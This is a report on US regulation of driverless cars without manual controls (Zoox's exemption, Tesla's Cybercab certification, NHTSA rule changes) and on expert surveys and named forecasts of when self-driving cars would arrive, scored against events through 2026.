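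NHTSA also considers how the car drives. According to Sidley's summary of its guidance, the agency expects applicants to describe their earlier testing, what the car can perceive, how it behaves in emergencies, and their safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the Zoox's equipment exceeds what the waived standards require, but that the agency still wants to make sure the driving system works properly. NHTSA uses the reporting conditions to check this.

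That is a reasonable way to supervise a hundred cars, but it means that NHTSA gave permission before it had proof. The exemption shows that the regulator found the hardware acceptable and saw no reason to keep the cars off the road. A crash rate would be much better evidence of how safely Zoox's cars drive. NHTSA can calculate one, because the demonstration exemption required Zoox to report each car's mileage every month along with its crashes. If the agency published that rate, outsiders could learn more about Zoox's driving than they can from the exemption.

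A lack of permission is equally weak evidence that a car drives badly, because Zoox did not need to change its software before it could charge for rides.

### Tesla certifies the Cybercab

On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin and told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable standards, an approach that Zoox had abandoned. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. The opening record, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), lists the investigation as AQ26002 and estimates that it covers 1,000 vehicles.

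Tesla has a strong commercial reason to avoid an exemption. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* notes that Elon Musk's plans depend on building millions of Cybercabs, and an exemption would limit Tesla to 2,500 a year. Adding a steering wheel and pedals would avoid both the exemption and its limit, but WardsAuto observes that they would take up a good deal of the cabin.

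On September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) describes in detail. The requests suggest two possible defenses.

The first defense is that some standards don't apply to a car with no driver. NHTSA asked Tesla to name each requirement it had treated as inapplicable and to justify the decision. The defense is plausible for some rules, such as a requirement about what the driver can see in a mirror, which arguably has no meaning without a driver. It is much harder to apply to the foot control, because the sentence in FMVSS 135 that requires one describes the brakes and doesn't mention a driver. NHTSA reminded Tesla that a maker cannot certify that a car complies with FMVSS 135 if it has no foot-operated brake.

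The second is that the Cybercab had controls when Tesla certified it. NHTSA asked whether a person can drive the car with temporarily attached controls, and whether Tesla relied on them for certification. If it did, Tesla also has to explain how it could lawfully remove them, since federal law prohibits companies from disabling equipment that a safety standard requires. NHTSA has not established that Tesla did any of this.

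Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply and got until October 30. It replied, but the public version is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). Companies often withhold parts of such answers, as Zoox did, but Zoox's redacted application is public. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can examine Tesla's legal argument, and NHTSA has not announced a finding.

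Tesla's position looks weak on the published text. Zoox made a similar argument about a similar car, and NHTSA's inspectors rejected it. Rob Grant, a former Cruise executive, told Axios that the Zoox decision helps Tesla because NHTSA has now acknowledged that the standards don't depend on how well the ADS performs. That may protect Tesla's camera-only system from one objection. But the foot-control rule never depended on how well the car drives, and Zoox still needed an exemption from it.

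Tesla's practical position is stronger. The Zoox investigation lasted 29 months, and NHTSA's closing record lists no fine or order to take the cars off the road. At the same pace, the Cybercab investigation would end in early 2029, perhaps after NHTSA has removed the foot-control rule. Removing the rule would not make the earlier certification correct, because a car must meet the standards in force when it is built. However, since July 2026 NHTSA has been able to exempt cars that have already been built. If Tesla loses the argument, it could apply for an exemption, and 1,000 cars would fit under the cap.

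An adverse finding could still hurt Tesla and might also put its Austin service at risk, because Texas law requires driverless cars to comply with the federal standards. Closing that service would leave only one public service using cars without manual controls, for a reason unrelated to how well the Cybercab drives.

### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA is changing the rules that caused these disputes. The table combines the status given in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* (July 30, 2026) with Zoox's list of exemptions. "Proposed" means that NHTSA has published a draft rule, and "planned" means that it has only announced that it intends to write one.

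| Standard | Subject of the change | Status | Zoox exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | Transmission shifting | Proposed | No |
| 103, 104 | Windshield defrosting and wiping | Proposed | Yes |
| 110 | Tire placards | Proposed | No |
| 135 | Brakes | Proposed | Yes |
| 101 | Controls and displays | Planned | No |
| 108 | Lights | Planned | Yes |
| 111 | Mirrors and rearview displays | Planned | Yes |
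| 126 | Electronic stability control | Planned | No |
| 201, 208 | Sun visors and warning labels | Planned | Yes |

The remaining standard on Zoox's list, number 205 on window glass, isn't in NHTSA's announcement, but Sidley reports that the agency is revising all eight. The brake proposal would drop the manual-control requirement only for vehicles that people can't drive, according to Alvarez (2026) in *NHTSA moves to drop manual brake-pedal requirement for driverless-only vehicles*, so a Waymo would still need its brake pedal.

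In September 2026, NHTSA expected to finish these updates "in the coming months" and said the existing standards would apply until then. Its history suggests a longer wait, because it took from March 2020 to March 2022 to go from proposing to completing an earlier set of changes that adapted the crash-protection standards to cars without steering wheels. If the brake rule takes as long, it will be ready in mid-2028. The agency is in more of a hurry now, but someone could challenge the final rules in court.

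Either date would leave time before the end of 2030, so the equipment rules probably won't determine whether people can buy a car without controls by then. Once NHTSA has finished, a company could certify such a car and sell it to anyone under federal law. States could still restrict where it drives.

NHTSA expects that the change may make individual exemptions unnecessary. But its conditions on remote assistants, monthly reports and stopping the fleet are attached to the exemption, so without one they would no longer apply. NHTSA could still collect crash reports, investigate defects and order recalls, but mostly after something had gone wrong.

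A performance standard for the driving itself would fill the gap. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million research consortium called A2SCEND, run with an affiliate of SAE International, to gather data for the first such standard. Morrison expects to have standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. The research, counted from July 2026, would end in July 2029, so either the first standard will come out before the research is complete or it will miss that date. Sidley considers both the content and the timing of the standards open questions.

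The task is harder than fixing the brake rule because US law requires safety standards to be objective, so two laboratories testing the same car should get the same result. Good driving is harder to measure that way than stopping distance. If NHTSA publishes a fixed set of track tests, companies can tune their software to pass them, which is Koopman's pesticide paradox again. If it measures crash rates on the road instead, the cars have to drive millions of miles before anyone knows whether they comply. The first standard will probably cover only a few specific driving skills.

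Congress is already considering a bill on one such skill, supporting emergency responders. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the House bill would require minimum standards for driverless cars to be set within two years, with civil penalties for companies that don't comply. It builds on Morrison's July letter about cars that get in responders' way. According to Baker Donelson, a draft House bill on commercial vehicles would go further by requiring makers of driverless trucks to document a safety case, though the firm thinks the wider effort in Congress has stalled.

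Safety advocates object that the government is removing old rules before it has written new ones. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that there seems to be "a finger on the scale" in favor of mass deployment, and that there is no evidence yet that the cars are safe. Waymo's crash record is strong evidence of safety on city streets, so her second claim is wrong about driverless cars in general. It is fair about the two companies whose cars have no steering wheel, since neither has published the figures needed to show that its cars are safe.

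Morrison answers that NHTSA can withdraw Zoox's exemption if it sees major safety problems and "will not hesitate" to use its enforcement powers. That is a good answer for a fleet that needs an exemption, but it will be weaker if the new rules arrive before the performance standard, because there will be no exemption to withdraw.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that commented on Zoox's application, takes the opposite view, arguing that applying driver-centered standards to a car without a driver "does nothing to enhance safety". That is right about sun visors and wipers that clear a driver's view, but less convincing about the controls, which also let a firefighter or mechanic move a stranded car. Still, the brake standard doesn't exist for that purpose, and it would be better to write a rule about moving stranded cars than to keep a pedal requirement because it happens to help.

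### Was the law the real obstacle?

People who think driverless cars are nearly finished often blame the law for holding them back. Their best example is the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals that General Motors and Cruise unveiled in January 2020. In February 2022, GM applied for an exemption to deploy up to 2,500 a year. NHTSA had still not decided in July 2024, when GM shelved the Origin and announced that Cruise would use the next Chevrolet Bolt instead. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, cited regulatory uncertainty about the Origin's unusual design and the Bolt's much lower cost.

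Waiting more than two years without an answer was a real obstacle and delayed the Origin, but Cruise failed for other reasons. If the federal standards had been its main problem, switching to the Bolt should have solved it, because the Bolt had a steering wheel and pedals and needed no exemption. GM instead stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis five months after the switch. Cruise had lost its California permits over a dragging crash that also involved a Bolt with ordinary controls.

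Zoox's four-year delay was due more to the law, though not entirely. Zoox spent more than two of those years defending a certification that NHTSA had doubted from the start. Applying for an exemption in 2022 might not have saved much time, given what happened to GM's application. Once Zoox applied, NHTSA took two months to grant the demonstration exemption and 11 months to grant the commercial one. The clearest cost to Zoox was the fares it lost during those 11 months.

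Zoox still had only 105 cars in July 2026. NHTSA had to approve each additional car for demonstrations, which may have slowed the fleet's growth, but the law is not the full explanation. The smoke recall that month, for example, was for a software problem.

Waymo is the best comparison because the federal equipment rules never blocked it. It opened a driverless service to the public in a suburb of Phoenix in October 2020. Nearly six years later it had about 3,800 cars, and they were having trouble with freeway roadworks. State permits delayed Waymo at times, particularly in California, but it spent most of those years making the cars work in more places and building the business. The law has therefore been a major obstacle to leaving out the steering wheel, but a much smaller one to operating without a human driver.

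### China and Germany

In China, the national government must approve a new model before anyone can sell it, and cities decide where driverless cars may run. Shenzhen's August 2022 regulations went further than most, allowing a fully self-driving car to have no manual controls and no driver, but only in areas and on roads designated by the traffic police. Baidu unveiled a robotaxi with a removable steering wheel the same summer, yet China's robotaxi companies built up their fleets mainly with cars that kept the wheel. Because national approval rules still applied in Shenzhen, this doesn't show what companies would do if they were free to remove the wheel, but it fits the American pattern in which companies expand first and remove the wheel later, if at all.

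Germany has allowed driverless cars since 2021, but only in approved areas. The federal motor transport authority must permit the vehicle, and the state must approve the operating area. A qualified person, called the technical supervisor, must be able to switch the car off remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes. In US federal law, the only comparable provisions for a remote human are the conditions in Zoox's exemption.

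The larger difference is that European approval covers how the car drives. Under a 2022 EU regulation, authorities assess the automated driving system before a car goes into service, using track and road tests, an audit of how the maker manages safety, and evidence from the maker. The regulation applies to vehicles with no driver's seat, and as adopted it limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year. Its safety guideline is no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation.

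At 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic, a fleet would need to drive about 750 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate, nearly three times the total distance Waymo has driven without a driver. No authority can wait for that before issuing a first permit, so European officials also have to rely on tests, simulation and documents. Their approval is better evidence of safe driving than an American exemption because somebody has examined the driving, but they still grant it before there is a crash record that could confirm the driving is safe.

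## Surveys of experts on when driverless cars would arrive

Since at least 2013, researchers and consultants have surveyed experts about when cars will drive themselves. Most answers fall between 2025 and 2035. So far the experts have been too optimistic about cars that people can buy and too pessimistic about driverless taxis in chosen areas. In the one industry survey with several editions, the expected dates have slipped by about a year for every year that has passed.

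### The forecasts of 2013 and 2014

Steven Underwood of the University of Michigan-Dearborn ran the most detailed early study. He used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and answer again. His 20 panelists came from robotics, automotive engineering and transport engineering. In 2013 they expected fully autonomous city cars in about 2025 and self-driving taxis in about 2030, according to WardsAuto.

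Those dates had not changed by the third and last round. Underwood's *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems* also reports answers from 217 people at a July 2014 symposium on automated vehicles. Each question asked for the year of market introduction. The brackets show the range of the middle half of the answers.

| System | Panel's median | Symposium's median |
|---|---|---|
| Low-speed shuttle in pedestrian zones | 2016 (2015–2017) | 2018 (2016–2020) |
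| Freeway driving, with the driver as fallback | 2018 (2017–2019) | 2019 (2018–2020) |
| Freeway driving, with the car able to stop safely by itself | 2019 (2018–2022) | 2020 (2018–2024) |
| Trucks following each other in a close "platoon" | 2020 (2019–2022) | 2020 (2019–2024) |
| Freeways and surface streets, with a driver who need not respond | 2025 (2024–2028) | 2025 (2024–2030) |
| Full automation, such as a robotic taxi | 2030 (2025–2035) | 2030 (2027–2035) |

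Underwood showed the symposium attendees the panel's answers before they gave their own. Someone who has just read "2025" is likely to write something close to it, so the attendees' similar forecasts do little to confirm the panel's. The same applies to the 157 people he polled at an automotive engineering conference that October.

The panelists influenced each other too. Across all the systems, they answered "never" nine times in the first round and once in the last. Underwood takes this as a sign of growing confidence in the technology, but panelists with unusual views may just as well have given way when they learned how unusual those views were.

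In a survey by IEEE, a professional association of engineers, more than 200 people gave the year they expected carmakers to remove steering wheels and other equipment from mass-produced cars. A majority thought mirrors, horns and emergency brakes would be gone by 2030, and steering wheels and pedals by 2035, according to The Auto Channel's *IEEE Survey Reveals Mass-produced Cars Will Not Have Steering Wheels, Gas/Brake Pedals* (2014). The announcement gives no median or spread. The respondents had attended an IEEE conference on intelligent vehicles or belonged to IEEE's transport society, and some were students.

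It is unclear what would make this forecast right. If Tesla's thousand or so Cybercabs count as mass-produced, the first mass-produced cars without steering wheels appeared in 2026, nine years before the deadline. If IEEE meant ordinary new cars in general, the forecast could still come true but looks unlikely to. Even the brake rule that NHTSA proposed in June 2026 would still require a brake pedal in any car a person can drive.

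### How the wording changes the date

Underwood's panel also shows how much forecasts depend on the exact event being predicted. In the second round he asked the same people about several versions of a car that could drive itself for a whole trip. The table also includes IEEE's steering-wheel question and a prediction from a 2012 IEEE press release, which Carrier Management reported.

| Event | Expected year | Source |
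|---|---|---|
| First sale, with the driver still "in the control loop" | 2025 | Underwood's panel |
| First sale, with the driver outside it | 2032 | Underwood's panel |
| Steering wheels gone from mass-produced cars | 2035 | IEEE, 2014 |
| Cars with the driver in the loop reach their peak of 70% of new sales | 2040 | Underwood's panel |
| Autonomous cars make up 75% of all cars | 2040 | IEEE, 2012 |
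| Cars with the driver outside the loop reach their peak of 70% of new sales | 2045 | Underwood's panel |

The experts' median answer was seven years later for cars that need no driver than for cars that still need one. The middle half of the answers also widened from three years (2025 to 2028) to fifteen (2025 to 2040). Asking when the technology would reach its peak share of new cars added another 13 to 15 years.

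Reaching a given share of all cars takes even longer than reaching that share of new-car sales, because old cars stay on the road. Suppose sales of the driver-in-the-loop type rise steadily from nothing in 2025 to 70% of new cars in 2040, and every car lasts 15 years. About 35% of the cars on the road in 2040 would then be of this type, which is the average share of sales over those 15 years. IEEE's forecast for 2040 is 75%, more than twice as high, so the two forecasts disagree even though they give the same year.

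Experts give the latest dates for cars that can drive anywhere. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) reports interviews in which the more optimistic experts expected Level 4 around 2030, starting with robotaxis, shuttles and deliveries. Five experts thought Level 5 would still be unavailable in 2050, and the study records "utopic" as a description of it. One reason given was that every vehicle on the road would have to be automated. SAE International's definition of Level 5 does not require this, so these experts may have been predicting the arrival of something harder to achieve than a car that can drive wherever a person can.

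### AI researchers and the truck driver

Surveys of AI researchers have asked about truck drivers rather than cars. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those contacted, 352 (21%) responded, though only about a hundred people received the questions on occupations. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do a truck driver's job by 2027.

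The job counts as automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than being able to drive, since a truck driver may also secure loads and deal with customers, but looser in that nobody has to build the machines. The 2022 and 2023 editions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The forecast falls due next year, but people could argue about the result for a long time, because they can observe when a company puts a truck on the road but not when doing so became feasible.

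Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In its questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022), the research group behind the surveys, asked some respondents how many years it would take for each of four occupations to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being automated. It gave other respondents fixed dates and asked for the probabilities. Fixed dates have consistently led to later forecasts, although the two versions should produce the same one.

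*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, shows the size of this effect most clearly in its question about when machines will outperform people at every task. Respondents asked for years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace, Stewart and colleagues average the two because they don't know which is more accurate. They do the same for the question about truck drivers, so "2027" combines answers that may have differed by years.

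The meaning of survey answers can change again when readers restate them. The 2022 edition, which had 738 responses according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), asked about the probability that machines could do the whole job of a truck driver. A chart based on it, HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023), describes truck driving as facing "an estimated 90% automation within the next 50 years", which sounds as if nine in ten truck drivers will lose their jobs.

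The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do the same 32 tasks, and the expected dates were on average a year earlier in 2023. None of those tasks was driving, so this is only indirect evidence that AI researchers have become more optimistic about driverless cars. Managers in the self-driving industry have become less optimistic.

### Dates that keep moving back

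The consultancy McKinsey surveyed industry decision-makers in 2021, 2023 and 2025. McKinsey reported that the 2023 respondents expected adoption two or three years later than the 2021 respondents had. About two years had passed between those surveys, so the expected wait for driverless cars was no shorter.

The latest McKinsey survey questioned 91 decision-makers in January 2025, according to the trade site Movemnt. McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports that expected dates had slipped by another one to two years for most uses. McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* dates the previous survey to the summer of 2023, about a year and a half earlier. Each wait in the table runs from the survey to the start of the expected year.

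| Milestone | 2023 survey | Wait | 2025 survey | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale worldwide | 2029 | 5.5 years | 2030 | 5 years |
| Fully autonomous trucking viable | 2031 | 7.5 years | 2032 | 7 years |
| Level 4 city pilots in private cars | 2030 | 6.5 years | 2032 | 7 years |

Over a year and a half, the expected wait for robotaxis and trucks fell by half a year, while the wait for private cars rose by half a year. If the wait for robotaxis kept falling at that rate, they would reach large scale in 2040. But the rate is calculated from two numbers rounded to whole years, so a little rounding could change it a lot. The newest survey is also already old for this purpose, because respondents answered before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public and before Zoox carried its first public passengers.

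McKinsey does not say how many rides count as "large scale", and a worldwide rollout is a different test from ten million paid rides a week in the US. Its forecast of 2030 therefore only slightly supports the near-term answer on large-scale service.

The results for private cars are more useful. In 2023, 52% of respondents expected the mass market to move to Level 3 or higher. In 2025 only 39% did, and 49% expected the mass market in 2035 to center on "L2+", advanced systems that still need a supervising driver. Because the respondents' companies would gain from selling more advanced systems, their doubts are good evidence that few ordinary buyers will have a car without a steering wheel by the end of 2030.

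### Scoring the forecasts

Most of the dates from Underwood's panel have now passed:

| Forecast | Median | What had happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed shuttle | 2016 | Companies were selling them by then, usually with an attendant aboard | Right |
| Freeway driving, driver as fallback | 2018 | GM sold a hands-free Level 2 system from 2017. No US buyer could get Level 3 at full freeway speed | Right for Level 2, wrong for Level 3 |
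| Freeway driving, safe stop by itself | 2019 | Waymo's taxis did it for parts of 2025 and 2026. No private car did | Wrong |
| Truck platoons | 2020 | Mostly trials, and Daimler gave up on the idea in 2019 | Wrong |
| Purpose-built driverless vehicle | 2024 | Zoox opened to the public in September 2025 | A year early |
| Freeways and surface streets | 2025 | Waymo's taxis did both from November 2025. No private car did | Right for taxis, wrong for private cars |
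| Full automation | 2030 | Driverless taxis have carried the public since 2020, in limited areas. No car can go anywhere | Ten years late for taxis, still open for Level 5 |

Of the forecasts in these surveys, the one for a purpose-built vehicle came closest to describing a car like the Zoox, and it was a good forecast. The panel's middle range was 2020 to 2025.

Three of the seven forecasts get two scores because the event they predicted was not defined clearly enough. Underwood classes the system that relies on the driver as a fallback as Level 3, but elsewhere he says its driver must monitor the road at all times, which would make it Level 2. His example of full automation is a robotic taxi that can do "the entire driving task on public roadways". Waymo's cars arguably do that in Phoenix, but his definition also requires the car to cope with all the conditions that a human driver manages.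 Depending on which readings are chosen, the forecasts can be used to argue that experts are very bad at this or very good at it.

The panel's agreement was a poor indicator of its accuracy. Half the answers on truck platoons fell within a three-year span, but truck platoons still have no real market. The panelists disagreed most about full automation, which they had good reason to be unsure about.

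Experts are sometimes too pessimistic. The panel expected the first driverless taxis to arrive a decade later than they did, so adding a few years to every expert forecast would be a mistake.

### Is one profession more cautious?

None of these surveys supports the common claim that computer scientists and industry managers expect driverless cars soon while human-factors researchers and transport engineers expect a long wait. Testing that claim would require asking all four groups for the date of the same event and publishing each group's answers separately, which none of these researchers did.

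Comparing different surveys doesn't help much. AI researchers in 2016 expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job by 2027, and industry managers in 2025 expected autonomous trucking to be viable by 2032. It is hard to tell whether the managers were more cautious, because they answered nine years later, about a different event, and after many companies had failed.

There are no dates to compare for human-factors researchers. *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving* draws on interviews with twelve of them in April and May 2015. They wanted cars up to Level 4 to keep the driver informed about what the car can do and what it is doing, but someone with that concern could still expect driverless cars soon.

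Within a single survey, different groups of respondents mostly gave similar answers. IEEE reported that students and people with more than 20 years in the field gave consistent answers. AI researchers who had studied in North America and those who had studied in Asia differed by less than six months on when machines could replace truck drivers, though they differed by ten years on shop assistants. In *Driverless Futures?*, Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) surveyed 80 people with a professional or personal interest in self-driving vehicles. They found only occasional substantial differences between those developing the technology and the rest, though they asked about attitudes rather than dates.

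The only hint of a difference between the groups is in how they ranked obstacles. Respondents at Underwood's symposium, who had mixed backgrounds including public policy and human factors, ranked legal liability as the hardest barrier to full automation and technology fourth. Those at the automotive conference, 85% of whom had trained in electrical or mechanical engineering, ranked technology last. IEEE's respondents also thought that law and consumer acceptance would be harder than technology. Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks suggests that they underestimated the technical difficulty, at least for driverless service at large scale.

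### Who answers, and what they have heard

Most people who answer these surveys like the idea of self-driving cars. Tennant and colleagues recruited their experts through personal contacts and online forums, and warn against reading too much into the results. On average, these experts were about as enthusiastic as the most technology-minded tenth of men in the general public. Only 31% thought a lack of human common sense would handicap self-driving vehicles, compared with majorities of the British and American public.

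Surveys of attendees at driverless-car symposiums probably miss people who think the technology is a dead end. The surveys of AI researchers have less of this problem because their invitations went to everyone who had published at certain conferences, or to a random sample of them. In 2016, Grace and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents and found only small differences in seniority, citations and country. But most AI researchers don't work on vehicles, so these better-sampled surveys rely on people who know less about driverless cars.

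The influence of commercial interest is harder to measure. Most of Underwood's panelists came from the car industry, and his report includes a chart of carmakers' announced plans. Nissan planned automated highway driving for 2018, and Tesla and Lexus for 2020. The panel's medians for freeway driving were 2018 and 2019. The panelists may have reached those years independently, or some may have helped set the companies' targets. But if they were mainly repeating the announcements, the agreement among the twenty experts added little evidence.

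## Named forecasts and bets, scored against events

Individual executives and engineers have also predicted when self-driving cars would arrive. Their forecasts are easier to judge than a survey's median because it is usually clear who said what and when. The optimists missed nearly every date they set, mostly by years. The skeptics did better, though some were wrong about driverless taxis, and most of their forecasts about cars that can drive anywhere are still unresolved.

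The same rule can score both sides. A forecast that something will happen by a certain date is wrong if the date passes without it, and a forecast that it will not happen before that date is wrong if it happens sooner. Until the event happens or the date passes, a forecast is open, however unlikely it looks.

### The optimists

When California's governor visited Google in September 2012 to sign a law on testing driverless cars, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand the number of years" until people would experience them, according to the Mountain View Voice (2012). In its 2014 blog post *Just press go*, Google presented a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals and a top speed of 25 mph. It planned to build about a hundred and, if all went well, to run a small pilot in California "in the next couple of years". In the later *Green lights for our self-driving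 vehicle prototypes*, Google said only that it hoped to run pilots "in the coming years".

In 2015, reporters asked Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, when people could buy such a car. Urmson, who had a 12-year-old son, said, "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license." Californians can get a license at 16, so Fortune (2015) took this to mean about four years. Most car executives at the time thought a commercial self-driving car was a decade or more away.

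Ford (2016) announced that a Level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals would be in commercial service "in high volumes" in 2021. It planned to run the car as a taxi or shared car within fixed areas. Ford expected to have about 30 self-driving test cars by the end of 2016.

General Motors set an even earlier date. Korosec (2018) reported in *GM Wants to Launch a Self-Driving Car Without a Steering Wheel* that GM had asked the US government to allow Chevrolet Bolts without manual controls, for a ride service by 2019. IEEE Spectrum noted in *GM Says* that GM had not made clear where the cars would drive or in what conditions. GM's Cruise gave no launch date when it unveiled the Origin in January 2020, according to Fortune (2020).

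Elon Musk has made the most forecasts. In December 2015 he expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years", according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk on Tesla's self-driving capabilities* (2019) lists many of his later forecasts. In April 2019 he predicted driverless Tesla taxis in some US markets in 2020, and a car with no steering wheel or pedals "probably two years from now".

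| Forecast | Date set | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: people can experience driverless cars | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | Three years late |
| Google, 2014: small California pilot of a car without controls | About 2016 | Waymo retired the prototypes in 2017. Zoox carried the public in San Francisco in late 2025 | Missed |
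| Urmson, 2015: a car on sale that his son could use without a license | 2019 | Nobody sells one | Missed |
| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy | End of 2017 | Tesla's private cars still need supervision | Missed |
| Ford, 2016: Level 4 taxis without controls, in high volumes | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen shut down their driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022 | Missed |
| GM, 2018: ride service in Bolts without controls | 2019 | GM never launched it and stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024 | Missed |
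| Musk, 2019: Tesla taxis with no driver | 2020 | The Austin service began in June 2025 with an employee aboard | At least five years late |
| Musk, 2019: a Tesla without a steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | The Cybercab began carrying the public in September 2026 | Five years late |

Google's people left themselves some room by stating a goal rather than making a promise. Brin could also point out that selected Phoenix residents were riding in Waymo's cars in 2017, though with an employee at the wheel. Ford's forecast specified the automation level, equipment, use and year, so its failure is much clearer. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told analysts after the company closed Argo that "we will have a very long road", according to The Wall Street Journal.

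Zoox and Tesla now run services much like the one Ford described, about five years after Ford's target date, although a fleet of a hundred cars or even a thousand hardly counts as "high volumes". The optimists were right that cars without steering wheels could carry paying passengers in a limited area, but they were badly wrong about when it would happen and often wrong about which company would do it.

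Forecasts about large-scale service have done worse. In 2016, US transportation secretary Anthony Foxx said that fully autonomous cars would be everywhere by 2021, according to The NESS's *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021). In 2017, the think tank RethinkX predicted that the number of passenger vehicles on US roads would fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030, according to Stanford Magazine's *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars*. That forecast hasn't reached its deadline, but some 200 million vehicles would have to leave US roads in four years for it to come true.

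### The skeptics

Gill Pratt, who headed Toyota's research institute, said at the CES trade show in Las Vegas in January 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to Level 5. He thought several manufacturers would probably have Level 4 cars in specific places within a decade, and that ride services might be the best early use. He expected it to take decades for a significant share of US cars to reach Level 4. Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017) gives the full speech.

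Steven Shladover, a transport engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, was more pessimistic about Level 5, meaning cars able to drive in every situation. In Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*, from 2016, he wrote that he used to say "after 2040", until people began quoting him as saying "in 2040". He now said that such cars would not arrive until 2075, though they might come sooner, "but not by much". He seems to have chosen 2075 partly to keep people from treating his forecast as a promise, and he gave no calculation for it.

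Some people in the industry were cautious too. Mitch Bainwol, then the head of a carmakers' lobby group, did not expect Level 5 cars to go on sale before 2025 and thought they would take about three decades to become the majority on US roads, according to The Register's *You're all too skeptical of super-duper self-driving cars, apparently* (2017).

| Forecast | What has happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
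| Shladover, 2016: Level 4 within about ten years | Waymo opened to the public in 2020 | Right |
| Shladover, 2016: its most widespread use will be private cars on freeways | City taxis came first | Wrong |
| Shladover, 2016: no driving in every situation until 2075 | No car can do it | Open |
| Pratt, 2017: several manufacturers with Level 4 in specific places by January 2027 | Zoox, Tesla and others have done it | Right |
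| Pratt, 2017: decades before much of the US fleet is Level 4 | The share is tiny | Open |
| Bainwol, 2017: no Level 5 on sale before 2025 | None was | Right |
| Koopman, 2026: a decade or more to train cars on enough rare events | Too early to tell | Open |

Pratt's forecast is the best of these because it could have been wrong in two ways. He predicted that limited service would come fairly soon and that unlimited driving would not, and so far he has been right about both.

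Shladover was right about the level of automation but wrong about the kind of car. He expected driverless parking garages, slow shuttles in pedestrian areas and, above all, private cars on mapped freeways in fair weather. He joked that in a city where pedestrians might run into the road, people should probably walk or take the subway. But Waymo has its best record in cities, and it has twice failed to handle freeway roadworks.

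One of his reasons for expecting a long wait has also weakened. He argued that developers needed basic breakthroughs in proving software correct, noting that software checks already accounted for half the cost of a new aircraft. Waymo reached its low crash rate on city streets without any public sign of such a breakthrough. His argument may still apply to a car that must drive everywhere without help.

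Other skeptics gave no date to score. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with automation, told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2016 that self-driving cars were "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment". Her judgment was correct, but it was about the cars of 2016. In a research brief for MIT, Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) listed the timing of any expansion beyond limited local services as a question they could not yet fully answer.

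According to PBS, the weaknesses Cummings listed included standing water and the directions of a police officer. Ten years later, flooded lanes and police holding back traffic were still causing trouble for Waymo's cars. Waymo ran a large taxi service despite both problems, so a car can be ready for paying passengers well before it can handle everything on her list.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

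Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, has kept the most careful public record of forecasts. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of dated predictions and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reprints them unchanged with his own rulings. The scores below apply the same rule to his predictions as to everyone else's.

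| Prediction of 2018 | No earlier than | What has happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in a Phoenix suburb in October 2020, and Cruise in San Francisco in 2022 | Right, narrowly |
| Such taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 | Right |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city with pickup and drop-off anywhere | 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 | Wrong by about eight years |
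| Taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo serves 13 to 15 areas | Open |
| Driverless taxis on all streets in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet | Open |

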